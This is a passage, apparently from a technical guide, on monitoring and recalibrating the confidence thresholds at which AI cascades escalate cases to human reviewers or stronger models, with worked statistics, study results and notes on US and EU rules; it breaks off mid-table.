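Waiting time shows whether people can keep up with the escalated cases. It can double when the number of cases rises by less than 6%, which is too small a change for the control band to catch reliably. The average wait for finished cases can look normal while other cases are stuck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an escalated case may stay unread, pass from team to team or leave a task suspended indefinitely. The operator should therefore also track the age of the oldest open case.

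### Combining human and automatic labels

Checking an audit sample takes people's time, so a monitor that uses only human labels reacts slowly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add many automatic labels and use the human ones to correct them. They build on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), whose tests use true labels to detect only shifts that noticeably worsen performance.

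Suppose people check 100 accepted answers and find that 6% are wrong. An automatic judge says that 3% of the same answers are wrong, and that 4% of another 1,500 are. The judge seems to miss errors, so the operator adds the difference between people and judge to its figure for the larger group:

$$4\% + (6\% - 3\%) = 7\%.$$

More generally, let $\bar h$ be the error rate that people find, $\bar a_L$ the judge's rate on the same cases, and $\bar a_U$ its rate on the cases that people haven't checked. The estimate is

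$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar a_U + (\bar h - \eta\,\bar a_L),$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the estimate depends on the judge. As long as both groups are random samples of the same traffic and $\eta$ comes only from earlier data, the estimate is right on average even with a bad judge. A better judge makes it less noisy.

The monitor averages these estimates over all time steps so far and calculates a lower bound $L_t$ that is valid at any time. It compares this with an upper bound $U_0$ on the error rate before deployment, and raises an alarm when

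$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If $U_0$ is 3.5% and $\epsilon$ is 2 points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound exceeds 5.5%. An average estimate of 7% isn't enough while its margin of error is 2 points, because the lower bound is then only 5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor with one human label and 15 unlabelled cases per time step:

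| Test | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | step 600 | step 760 | step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | step 500 | step 530 |

The automatic labels saved 30 to 40 human labels, but the delay was still long. A monitor that used no human labels never raised an alarm in the photograph test. On the language-model questions, a stronger judge brought the alarm earlier, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. Most of these experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so an operator who wanted a stricter limit would have to wait longer for an alarm.

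GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* shows the same trade-off in a simulation of a customer-service assistant. Each week an automatic judge grades 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. The assistant makes things up in 28% of conversations, and the operator wants an alarm if the rate passes 30%. Over 50 weeks without drift, computing a new confidence interval each week gave four false alarms, while the monitor gave none.

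In a second run, the true rate began to climb after about 15 weeks and eventually reached 63%. The weekly intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before anything had changed. The monitor did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was already about 55%, even though it was set to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm. Much of the delay came from averaging over the whole history, including the good early weeks. GLIDE suggests averaging only the most recent batches to make the monitor more sensitive to new drift.

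## How can a threshold be recalibrated when most new labels come from escalated cases?

An operator can recalibrate a threshold by having reviewers check a random sample of accepted cases, which the system answers itself, and by giving those labels more weight than labels from escalated cases. Without such a sample, the operator knows how often the system is wrong on escalated cases but not on accepted ones. The right correction then depends on what has changed.

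### Why escalated cases are a poor sample

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. Machine-learning researchers formalised it in 2017, but medical statisticians described a closely related problem, verification bias, as early as 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, the tested patients give a biased estimate of how accurate a diagnosis is.

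In a cascade, the decision is whether to escalate. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases:

| | Cases | Wrong answers | Error rate | Labels from routine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 360 | 4% | 0 |
| Escalated | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 760 | 7.6% | 1,000 |

The 1,000 labels show that the model is wrong on 40% of escalated cases, but they give no direct information about the 4%.

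*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which analysts can work out results for all cases, including unlabeled ones. The first is that, given the recorded information, whether a case gets a label does not depend on the right answer. A cascade usually meets this condition because the system logs the score it uses to decide which cases to escalate. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. A cascade without audits fails this condition because cases above the threshold never get labels.

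### How many accepted cases to check

If reviewers check $n$ accepted cases at random and the true error rate is $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 4\%$ and an audit sample of 180 cases (2% of those accepted), the margin is 2.9 percentage points. The sample would contain about seven errors, for which an exact calculation gives a range of 1.6% to 7.8%. An audit of this size would reveal a very high error rate but could easily miss a doubling of the current one. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 1,475 cases, which at ten minutes each is 246 hours of work instead of 30.

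The operator can save some of this work by checking more cases just above the threshold, where errors are more common. Suppose 1,000 accepted cases lie there, with an error rate of 18%, while the other 8,000 have a rate of 2.25%. The best split of 180 checks puts 44 in the first group and 136 in the second. This narrows the margin of error from 2.9 points to 2.5, a useful but modest gain. Moving nearly all the checks to the first group would be a mistake because half of the errors are in the second.

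Reviewers' own mistakes matter more here than they do for escalated cases. If reviewers misjudge 5% of answers in either direction, an audit of a system with 4% accepted error will find

$$0.04 \times 0.95 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 8.6\%.$$

More than half of the apparent errors would be correct answers that a reviewer marked as wrong. An operator who knows the reviewers' error rate can subtract its effect, but having a second person check every apparent error the audit finds is safer.

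### Combining audited and escalated cases

The operator now has 1,180 labels, and about 407 of them mark wrong answers. Simply pooling them gives an error rate of 34%, far above the true 7.6%. To correct for this, the operator divides each label by the probability $\pi_i$ that the case would get one:

$$\text{estimated number of wrong answers} = \sum_{\text{labelled wrong}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

Every escalated case gets a label, so its weight is 1. An accepted case has a 2% chance of getting one, so its weight is 50. With 400 wrong answers among the escalated cases and 7 among the labeled accepted cases, the estimate is 400 × 1 + 7 × 50 = 750 wrong answers, or an error rate of 7.5%.

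The same weights can be used to redraw a calibration curve or choose a new threshold, but one more error in the audit sample would add 50 errors to the estimated total.

The labels from routine reviews are more useful for lowering a threshold than for raising it. If the threshold is 0.90, every case between 0.85 and 0.90 has a label, so the operator can measure how often the model would be wrong if it accepted them. To decide whether to raise the threshold to 0.95, the operator needs the error rate between 0.90 and 0.95, where only 2% of cases have labels. An operator who uses only the routine labels will therefore have plenty of evidence for escalating less but none for escalating more.

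Labels also arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies how a system can learn when to escalate, treats human feedback as selective and delayed. If cases wait eleven days for review, today's labels describe traffic from eleven days ago.

### Which repair fits which shift

| Repair | What it fixes | When it fails | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold to restore the old escalation rate | All scores have risen or fallen together | The cases themselves are harder or easier | None |
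| Refit the map from score to probability | Scores rank cases as before but no longer match accuracy | The ranking has changed, or many scores are tied | A few dozen or more |
| Correct for changed prevalence | The mix of right answers has changed, but inputs with the same answer look as before | Any other shift | Enough to estimate the new mix |
| Set separate thresholds | Scores mean different things in known groups | A group has too few labels | A sample from each group |
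| Retrain the model | The right answers or the ranking have changed | Labels are scarce or unrepresentative | Hundreds to thousands |

#### Restoring the old rate

Restoring the old escalation rate takes the least work of any repair, but it is also the easiest to misuse. It suits model updates like those Shire and Kim studied, but not the insurer's wet autumn, when the model's low confidence in the extra claims was justified.

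An operator can tell these situations apart by rescoring a fixed set of old cases. If the scores change, something in the system has changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this check whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings change.

#### Refitting the map

Platt scaling works like temperature scaling but also adds a constant to the log-odds:

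$$\text{new log-odds} = a \times \text{old log-odds} + b.$$

Platt scaling's constant, $b$, matters when scores are too high or too low throughout. If answers with a score of 0.5 are right 70% of the time, Platt scaling can correct them by adding $b = 0.85$ to their log-odds, whereas temperature scaling can't because it only divides the log-odds, which are zero. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls, but it needs more data and can give different cases the same score.

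Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well such maps transfer between tasks. Eight small language models stated the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from mathematics to summarisation. The researchers fitted each map on one task and tested it on another, 448 times in all. They measured the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Before correction, the Brier score averaged 0.414.

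| Method | Labels from | Change in Brier score | Tests where it did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | 16 cases of the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 cases of the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the new task were enough for a useful correction, because temperature scaling estimates only one number. The new labels' advantage is uncertain for temperature scaling, since the two temperature methods' uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The advantage was clearer for Platt scaling on four larger models, where a map from the old task did harm in 55% of tests. But the 16 cases were a random sample of the new task, and using 16 escalated cases instead would have given a map fitted only to low scores.

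Proving that a calibration map is bad takes far more labels than improving it. With 1,024 labels, Afrin and Shihab's formal test detected only 13% of the maps whose calibration error exceeded the test's tolerance.

A new map also changes how many answers pass the old threshold. In another of their tests, the models accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.5. A Platt map fitted on other tasks cut the share accepted from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The operator therefore has to test the map and the threshold together.

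Refitting a temperature cannot change a probability of exactly 1.00. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Jev, a commercial model that picks one of several options and returns a probability for each. Its interface rounds to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers had a probability of exactly 1.00.

#### Correcting for changed prevalence

If only the mix of right and wrong answers has changed, the operator can correct every score with Bayes' rule. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, describes a cascade in which the first model updates its estimate of its own success as it writes. It starts from a prior, the share of cases $\pi$ that it usually gets right, and adds the evidence from each step:

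$$\log\frac{B}{1-B} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_s \lambda(e_s).$$

Here $B$ is the estimated probability of success, $e_s$ is a signal such as the model's uncertainty about its next word, and $\lambda(e_s)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of that signal's frequency in successful answers to its frequency in failed ones. Shaikh proposes giving each domain its own prior and using the same $\lambda$ for all of them.

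In Shaikh's simulation, the prior is 0.60, the stronger model is right with probability $q = 0.90$, an escalation costs $\gamma = 0.15$ and an error costs $L = 1$. At the end of an answer, the model should escalate if $B$ is below

$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L} = 0.75.$$

This is the earlier cost rule with the stronger model in the reviewer's place.

Suppose the signals in one answer are three times as common in successes as in failures. If the model gets 60% of cases right, the prior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the final odds are 4.5 and $B$ is 0.82. This is above the threshold of 0.75, so the model answers the case itself. In a new domain where it gets only 40% right, the prior odds are 0.67. The same signals then give final odds of 2 and a $B$ of 0.67, so the correction makes the model escalate even though the threshold hasn't changed.

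The new prior must come from a representative sample. In the example with 10,000 cases, the model is right on 92.4% of all cases but only 60% of escalated ones. An operator who used 60% as the prior would escalate far too many cases.

The correction also assumes that successes and failures still produce the same signals as before. Confident errors break that assumption, and a new prior can't separate them from successes that look the same. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%.

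Afrin and Shihab found that real changes of task rarely fit this pattern. When they changed only the share of correct answers, a correction that estimated the new share without labels improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and one that used the true share improved it to 0.173. When they moved between real tasks, the label-free correction did harm in 49% of tests and made the average score worse than it was with no correction.

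#### Separate thresholds

Separate thresholds help when the operator knows which groups differ, as with the two software versions in the Scottish breast-screening test. Brom and Weigang tested this with short user requests in 52 languages and regional variants, aiming for 95% accuracy on accepted cases. A threshold set on English met that target for Jev in only 8 of the other 51. Jev's accepted cases in English were 96.2% correct, only about 1.2 points above the target, so a small drop in accuracy was enough to miss it. Jev's calibration error was low in every language, so checking it would not have revealed the missed targets.

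For Laya, a weaker model with public weights, the English threshold met the target only in Japanese. When the researchers set a threshold for each language, using 1,000 labelled cases and a strict test like Jung and colleagues', Laya met the target in 35 of the 51 languages. But it then accepted a median of only 45 cases in every 1,000, so the separate thresholds mostly showed that the model was too weak to work alone in these languages.

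Thresholds are also harder to recalibrate for small groups. Brom and Weigang calculate that one version of their test needs at least 58 labelled accepted cases, all of them correct, to support a 95% target. If 2% of accepted cases are audited, a group needs about 2,900 accepted cases to produce 58 labels.

#### Retraining

Of these repairs, only retraining can teach the model new answers, but it may not be the best first response. Brom and Weigang compared several repairs on streams of 9,000 requests to Laya. They labelled every escalated case and a random 5% of accepted ones, and set the cost of an error at ten times that of a review. Partway through each stream, they introduced new topics, swapped the correct labels of some request types, or switched from Portuguese to English. The language switch barely harmed the model's performance. The table gives the average cost per case and, in brackets,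 the share of 500-case windows after the change in which accuracy on accepted cases was below 95%.

| Repair | New topics | Swapped labels | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 (94%) | 0.883 (96%) | 0.427 (3%) |
| Retrain every 3,000 cases | 0.720 (83%) | 0.806 (62%) | 0.466 (26%) |
| Re-estimate accuracy at each confidence level | 0.742 (57%) | 0.781 (38%) | 0.406 (0%) |
| Set a new threshold every 500 cases | 0.668 (37%) | 0.773 (21%) | 0.413 (0%) |

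Resetting the threshold worked best under both harmful changes because it sent more cases to people, although it left the model's mistakes in place. It used 302 labels per 1,000 cases with the new topics and 572 with the swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for a method that retrained only when the audits showed a problem. An organisation without spare reviewers could not have used it. Even with the reset threshold, more than a third of the windows missed the target after new topics arrived, so the model still needed attention.

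The method that waited for the audits was slow, because a 5% audit produced only about 25 labels per window. It typically started retraining 1,924 cases after the new topics arrived and 2,792 cases after the labels were swapped. Selective labels were also a problem, because the method set its new threshold on recent labels that included too many hard, escalated cases. When the labels were swapped, this step was fixed by searching more strictly for the threshold and weighting cases to account for their chance of being labelled. When the new topics arrived, it was fixed by setting the threshold on cases that the model had not just trained on.

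If the operator can predict a shift, retraining may need no new labels. Brom and Weigang added random typing errors to half of Laya's training examples. Its accuracy on Portuguese text with errors rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean text, where it did no worse than before.

### Labels from the stronger model

A stronger model can label far more cases than people can. *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a cascade that learns entirely from such labels. A very simple classifier and BERT answer the easy cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of date, answers the rest. The system treats GPT-3.5's answers as correct and trains the smaller models on them. It also trains a small network for each smaller model to predict when that model will disagree with GPT-3.5, and it escalates when the prediction is above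 0.5.

Only cases that reached GPT-3.5 have labels, so the labeled sample is selective. To reduce this problem, the system also sends cases to GPT-3.5 at random, but less and less often over time. These random cases work like an audit sample, but the system collects very few of them by the time a late shift arrives. An operator who wanted to detect late shifts would have to keep the probability of random escalation above some minimum.

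The cascade's average accuracy changed little under two shifts in film reviews. It was 90.8% with reviews in random order, 90.2% when they went from shortest to longest, and 90.9% when all the comedies came last. But GPT-3.5, the stronger model that supplied the labels, was right on about 94% of these reviews, so the tests don't show what happens when that model is also less accurate on the new inputs.

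Models often struggle with the same inputs. In Shaikh's test on programming tasks, a small model failed 97 of 257, and a larger model from the same family also failed 43 of those 97. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even from different companies. A model used as a judge marked weaker models' errors as correct whenever it made the same ones, so it overestimated their accuracy.

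An audit by a stronger model can miss a shift if the two models share more of their errors afterward. Suppose 4% of accepted answers are wrong, and the stronger model repeats a quarter of those errors but makes no others. The audit then measures an error rate of 3%. If the true rate rises to 8% after a shift and the stronger model repeats five out of eight errors, the audit still measures 3%. If the operator uses these labels to refit the map, the shared errors count as correct answers, and the model's confidence in them grows.

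Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found shared errors across many combinations of models and prompts. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. A more direct remedy is to have people check a random subset of the model-labelled sample and use the results to correct the total, as in Zhang and colleagues' monitoring method.

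A stronger model can also change how the weaker one answers without retraining it. In Wu and colleagues' cascade, the stronger model writes notes on how it solved each escalated problem, and the weaker model receives them when a similar problem arrives. This cut calls to the stronger model by up to 48%. But the threshold stays where it was before the notes existed. Wu and colleagues prove that error among accepted answers falls if the notes let more cases pass the threshold and reduce the number of wrong answers among those that pass. If the stronger model is confidently wrong about a new kind of problem, its notes could pass the mistake to the weaker model, and the proof's assumption would fail.

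### Putting a new threshold into use

It makes sense to recalibrate a threshold when there is a new model, prompt or piece of equipment, when an audit finds too many errors, or when the cost of errors or reviews changes. The escalation rate alone is not a good reason. The operator knows about a new model or prompt in advance, so they should test it before release.

The operator can first run the new threshold in the background, recording which cases it would have escalated while the old threshold stays in use. The logged scores are enough for this if only the threshold or the calibration map changes, but a new model or prompt has to process the cases again.

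Comparing two thresholds requires labels only for cases that one would accept and the other would escalate. Suppose a higher threshold would escalate 600 of the 9,000 accepted cases. Reviewers check 200 of the 600 at random and find 30 errors, or 15%, with a margin of about 5 percentage points. If preventing one error is worth ten reviews, escalating these cases is worthwhile when more than 10% are wrong, so the higher threshold is probably better. It would prevent about 90 errors, but the queue would grow from 1,000 cases to 1,600, which the reviewers may not be able to handle. This comparison takes 200 labels, far fewer than the 1,475 needed to measure the error rate among accepted cases to within one percentage point.

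The operator should choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cascades of a cheap model and a larger one. On six sets of judgements, the threshold that was best in hindsight let the cascade match the best large model at 10% to 59% of its cost. When the researchers chose the threshold on half of the data, the cascade matched that model on the other half only 46% to 64% of the time.

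Each threshold needs a version record that includes the model, the prompt, the map from score to probability and the calibration set. If a release goes wrong, the operator has to restore all of them together, since an old threshold can have a very different effect with a new map. The log should also keep each case's chance of being labeled when it was handled. A case with a score of 0.92 had a 2% chance when the threshold was 0.90, but would be certain to be labeled at a threshold of 0.95. Using the new probability for the old label would give it a weight of 1 instead of 50.

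### Rules for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance approval for changes to a medical device's AI software. It submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and what risks they carry. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers, and the guidance sets out when a change still requires one. The December 2024 version had already added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals.

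A maker of breast-screening software could describe in such a plan how it will set a new threshold when a hospital's machines get new software, how many labelled images it will use, and what results the threshold must achieve. If the plan didn't cover the change, the company would have to work out whether it needed a new regulatory application, perhaps while its screening software was recalling far too many women.

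The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, takes a similar approach. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. A change that could affect the system's compliance with the Act can require a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned for it in the original one. The Act as passed applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest, so in late 2026 they do not yet bind makers of screening software.

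## Should a threshold adjust itself while the system runs?

A threshold can adjust itself without labels to keep the escalation rate on target. But if the cases have become harder, holding the rate steady leaves more wrong answers among the accepted ones. A threshold can also adjust itself to limit errors, but this requires labels and lets the review queue grow. Automatic adjustment is therefore safest within preset limits and with an ongoing audit of accepted cases.

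### A controller for the escalation rate

The simplest controller moves the threshold slightly after every case. Let $t_n$ be the threshold when case $n$ arrives, $r$ the target escalation rate and $\gamma$ a small step size. Let $e_n$ be 1 if the system escalates the case and 0 if it accepts it. Then

$$t_{n+1} = t_n + \gamma\,(r - e_n).$$

With a target escalation rate of 20% and a step of 0.01, each escalated case lowers the threshold by 0.008 and each accepted case raises it by 0.002. These changes cancel out when the system escalates one case in five.

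The average rate approaches the target on any sequence of scores between 0 and 1, however the inputs change. The proof first shows that the threshold can't go far outside this interval. If it is at or below 0, no score is below it, so the system accepts the next case and the threshold rises. If it is above 1, every score is below it, so the system escalates the next case and the threshold falls. A threshold that starts between 0 and 1 therefore stays between $-\gamma(1-r)$ and $1+\gamma r$, a range of length $1+\gamma$.

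The rest is addition. If the system escalates $E$ of the first $N$ cases, the updates sum to

$$t_{N+1} - t_1 = \gamma\,(Nr - E), \quad\text{so}\quad \left|\frac{E}{N} - r\right| = \frac{|t_{N+1}-t_1|}{\gamma N} \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma N}.$$

With a step of 0.01 and 10,000 cases, the gap is at most 1.01/100, or about one percentage point. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) used the same argument for errors rather than escalations.

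The same sum works for any run of consecutive cases, so with a step of 0.01, reviewers never receive more than 101 cases above the target share in any run. But the controller fixes only the share, so if the number of incoming cases doubles, the queue doubles too, unless the operator recalculates the target from the number of cases people can review.

A larger step corrects drift faster but makes the threshold fluctuate more. In the earlier forum example, 6% of comments score between 0.90 and 0.92, so a drop of 0.02 in all scores raises the escalation rate from 20% to 26%. With a step of 0.01, the controller removes about 95% of that excess within 100 comments. But the chance order of easy and hard comments also keeps moving the threshold, so the underlying rate typically strays about 5 points from its target even when nothing has changed. A step of 0.001 reduces this deviation to about 1.5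 points, but recovery then takes about 1,000 comments, and the proven limit on the gap after 10,000 cases loosens to 10 points. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, and their analysis supports larger steps when conditions change faster.

The controller can hit a target rate when many scores are tied, which no fixed threshold can do. GPT-5.2 gave many answers a stated confidence of exactly 95%, so a controlled threshold would keep crossing 0.95, escalating some of these answers to people and accepting others based only on when they arrived.

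### What a steady rate can cost

The system in the earlier example handles 10,000 cases and escalates the 1,000 with the lowest scores. It is wrong on 40% of those and 4% of the rest. Suppose the work becomes harder, so the number of cases scoring below the old threshold doubles to 2,000, and the scores are as reliable as before. A controller with a 10% escalation target lowers the threshold until only 1,000 of them are escalated. The other 1,000, which have higher scores, are no longer reviewed. Suppose 30% of those answers are wrong, compared with 50% of the ones people still review.

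| | Before | Harder cases, fixed threshold | Harder cases, rate held at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 9,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 360 | 320 | 620 |
| Accepted error | 4.0% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Escalated answers that are wrong | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Cost, if a review costs 1 and an error 10 | 4,600 | 5,200 | 7,200 |

The controller saves 1,000 reviews and lets through 300 more errors. It also removes the operator's easiest warning, a change in the escalation rate, because it holds that rate at 10%. The shift appears instead in the threshold, which has fallen, and in the overturn rate, which has risen from 40% to 50%. An operator who uses a rate controller should therefore put the control band around the threshold.

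If a new model version had simply given the same cases lower scores, moving the threshold in the same way would have fixed the problem. Shire and Kim's updates were mostly of this kind, since the probes still ranked prompts well. The controller would also have helped the image cascade that escalated fewer images as they degraded, by raising the threshold and sending more of them to the larger model. A rate controller works as if the share of cases needing help never changes, and the scores alone can't show whether it has.

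### Controlling errors instead

Gibbs and Candès designed their method, adaptive conformal inference, for systems that give a set of possible answers, or a range, and miss when the right answer lies outside it. After each case the method compares the outcome with a target miss rate $\alpha$:

$$\alpha_{n+1} = \alpha_n + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_n),$$

where $\text{err}_n$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_n$, which makes the next set larger. Ordinary conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, but this method's long-run miss rate approaches the target on any sequence of cases.

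They tested it on daily forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a target of 90% coverage. The ordinary method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each forecast had an independent 90% chance of covering the true value. The adaptive method worked for all 12 shares they examined, but they chose the four shown in detail because the ordinary method clearly failed on them.

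*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream. A system could meet a 3% error target over a year by making no errors for nine months and having a 12% error rate for the other three.

A cascade can use the same idea with a threshold on confidence. Let $w_n$ be 1 if the system accepts case $n$ and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise, and let $\alpha$ now be the largest acceptable share of such cases. The update is

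$$t_{n+1} = t_n + \gamma\,(w_n - \alpha).$$

If the threshold rises above 1, the system escalates everything and can't accept a wrong answer, so the threshold falls again. It therefore never exceeds $1+\gamma$. Summing the updates as before gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \le \alpha + \frac{1+\gamma-t_1}{\gamma N}.$$

If the threshold starts at 0.90 and moves in steps of 0.01, the share of wrong accepted answers over 10,000 cases can exceed its target by at most 0.11 percentage points. In the example with harder cases, this controller would keep wrong accepted answers near 360, and the queue would grow to almost 2,000.

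To adjust itself, a threshold needs to know after every accepted case whether the answer was wrong. In share price forecasting, the next day's price provides that information. But a cascade gets most of its labels from the cases it did not accept, an instance of the selective labels problem.

### When labels arrive only sometimes

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapted the method to robots that learn by copying a person and can ask for help during a task. The robot predicts its next action and puts an interval around the prediction. When a label arrives, in the form of the person's own action, the method updates the interval's width $q$ by

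$$q_{n+1} = q_n + \frac{\gamma}{p_n}\,(\text{err}_n - \alpha),$$

where $p_n$ was the probability of getting a label at that moment. Without a label, $q$ stays the same. Dividing by $p_n$ lets each label stand for the similar moments that produced none, as in the weighting of audited cases. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

In a simulation, a robot carried a cup to the place a person preferred, and the person's preference changed partway through the trial. Before the change, the person intervened at random about 20% of the time. After it, the robot's requests under the new method immediately raised this rate to about 60%. With an older method, which asks when several copies of the robot's policy disagree, the rate stayed near 30%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar jump in requests with a real robot arm that wiped a whiteboard, when its teacher switched from straight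 strokes to zigzags. When only the robot's starting position changed, the new method did about as well as the older ones.

The random interventions supplied labels even while the robot was confident. Random audits could do the same in a cascade, but each update would be divided by the small audit probability, so the threshold would move in large jumps. With audits of 2% of accepted cases and a step of 0.01, one audited wrong answer would raise the threshold by almost 0.5. Limiting that jump to 0.01 would require a step of 0.0002. After 10,000 cases, the error rate, averaged over the random choice of audits, could then exceed its target by up to 5.5 points instead of 0.11.

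Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study the strictest version of the problem, in which a system either answers a case or asks for its label, and never learns whether its answers were right. Their method requests labels at random and uses each one to update a running score for every candidate threshold, since the label shows how each candidate would have done on that case. For a stream of $T$ cases, the method requests a fraction of about $T^{-1/3}$ of the labels, which is 4.6% of 10,000 cases or 1% of a million.

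The guarantee is loose for short streams. With six candidate thresholds, the formula guarantees coverage only to within 17 percentage points of the chosen level after 10,000 cases, and to within 4 points after a million. Results in practice were much better. The researchers trained a small model to sort prompts into one safe and 13 risky categories, then tested it on prompts rewritten to evade detection, where its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. With labels for about 5% of prompts, the new method needed only slightly larger answer sets than adaptive conformal inference did with every label. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing strategically when to ask for a label can't improve the worst-case guarantee over asking at random, which favours random audits.

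Other systems get feedback on the answers they give. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), earlier methods for partial feedback assumed that cases came from one unchanging source. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) dropped that assumption for a chatbot that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Their method learns from a thumbs up or down. For each question, it draws one of 1,000 candidate thresholds, favouring those that have done well. It also applies each rating to every other threshold that would have led to the same answer, so it learns much faster than a method that scores only the threshold it used.

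With GPT-5.4 and a target error of 10%, accepted error over 60,000 questions was 7.0% when a harder set made up a fifth of the questions and 13.8% when it made up four fifths. The second figure misses the target but is within the guarantee, which still allows error to exceed the target by more than 5 points after that many questions. Across the mixes and the two models tested, error was about 16% to 21% on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one. The guarantee covers only the stream as a whole, so it doesn't protect users who ask mostly hard questions. In the experiments, a smaller model rated every answer, whereas real users skip most ratings and can't always tell when an answer is wrong.

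### Budgets that follow the traffic

Money is easier to control than error because the bill arrives with every call. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes a router that picks one of three language models for each prompt and keeps the average cost per prompt under a ceiling $B$. The models are now dated, but their prices differ by a factor of about 530. The router keeps a smoothed average of recent costs, $\bar c$, and a penalty $\lambda$ on expensive models, which it updates after each prompt:

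$$\lambda_{n+1} = \lambda_n + 0.05\left(\frac{\bar c_n}{B} - 1\right),$$

limited to between 0 and 5. This is the rate controller again, with spending in place of escalations. Whenever the penalty is above zero, the router also refuses to use any model whose price exceeds the highest price in the pool divided by $1+\lambda$. It learns which model suits which prompt from quality scores and gradually forgets old ones, so that a score from 333 prompts ago has about 37% of its original weight.

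In one test, the price of the most expensive model dropped to almost nothing for 608 prompts and then returned to normal. The table shows average spending as a multiple of the lowest spending ceiling, $0.0003 per prompt.

| | With budget control | Same router without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prices | 1.01 | 2.62 |
| Expensive model almost free | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Normal prices again | 1.04 | 5.50 |

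The router without budget control had learned to use the expensive model while it was cheap, and kept using it when the price went back up.

In another test, the middle model's quality dropped while its price stayed the same. Under a moderate budget, the router cut that model's share of prompts from 71% to 50%. After the model recovered, its share rose only to 54%, and average quality was 0.863, compared with 0.885 at the start. A version with no budget limit kept its quality at about 0.926 during the drop by spending 24% more. As with the review queue, the operator's choice of target determines what gets worse when conditions deteriorate.

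Taberner-Miller notes that no existing proof covers this combination of techniques. The tests replayed recorded answers, each with a quality score from an AI judge, so they provide little evidence about live traffic with late or missing feedback. The ceiling applies to the average prompt, so a surge in the number of prompts can still exceed a total budget.

Rath (2026), in *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?*, simulated such a surge for an online shop that decides how to promote each item. A simple rule handles most items, and a language model handles those that look both difficult and valuable. On three peak days out of 30, the number of items rose 2.5-fold and the mix shifted towards luxury goods. Four policies handled the peak as follows:

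| Policy | Valuable items sent to the language model | Cost over three peak days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds, no budget | 70.1% | 8,188 |
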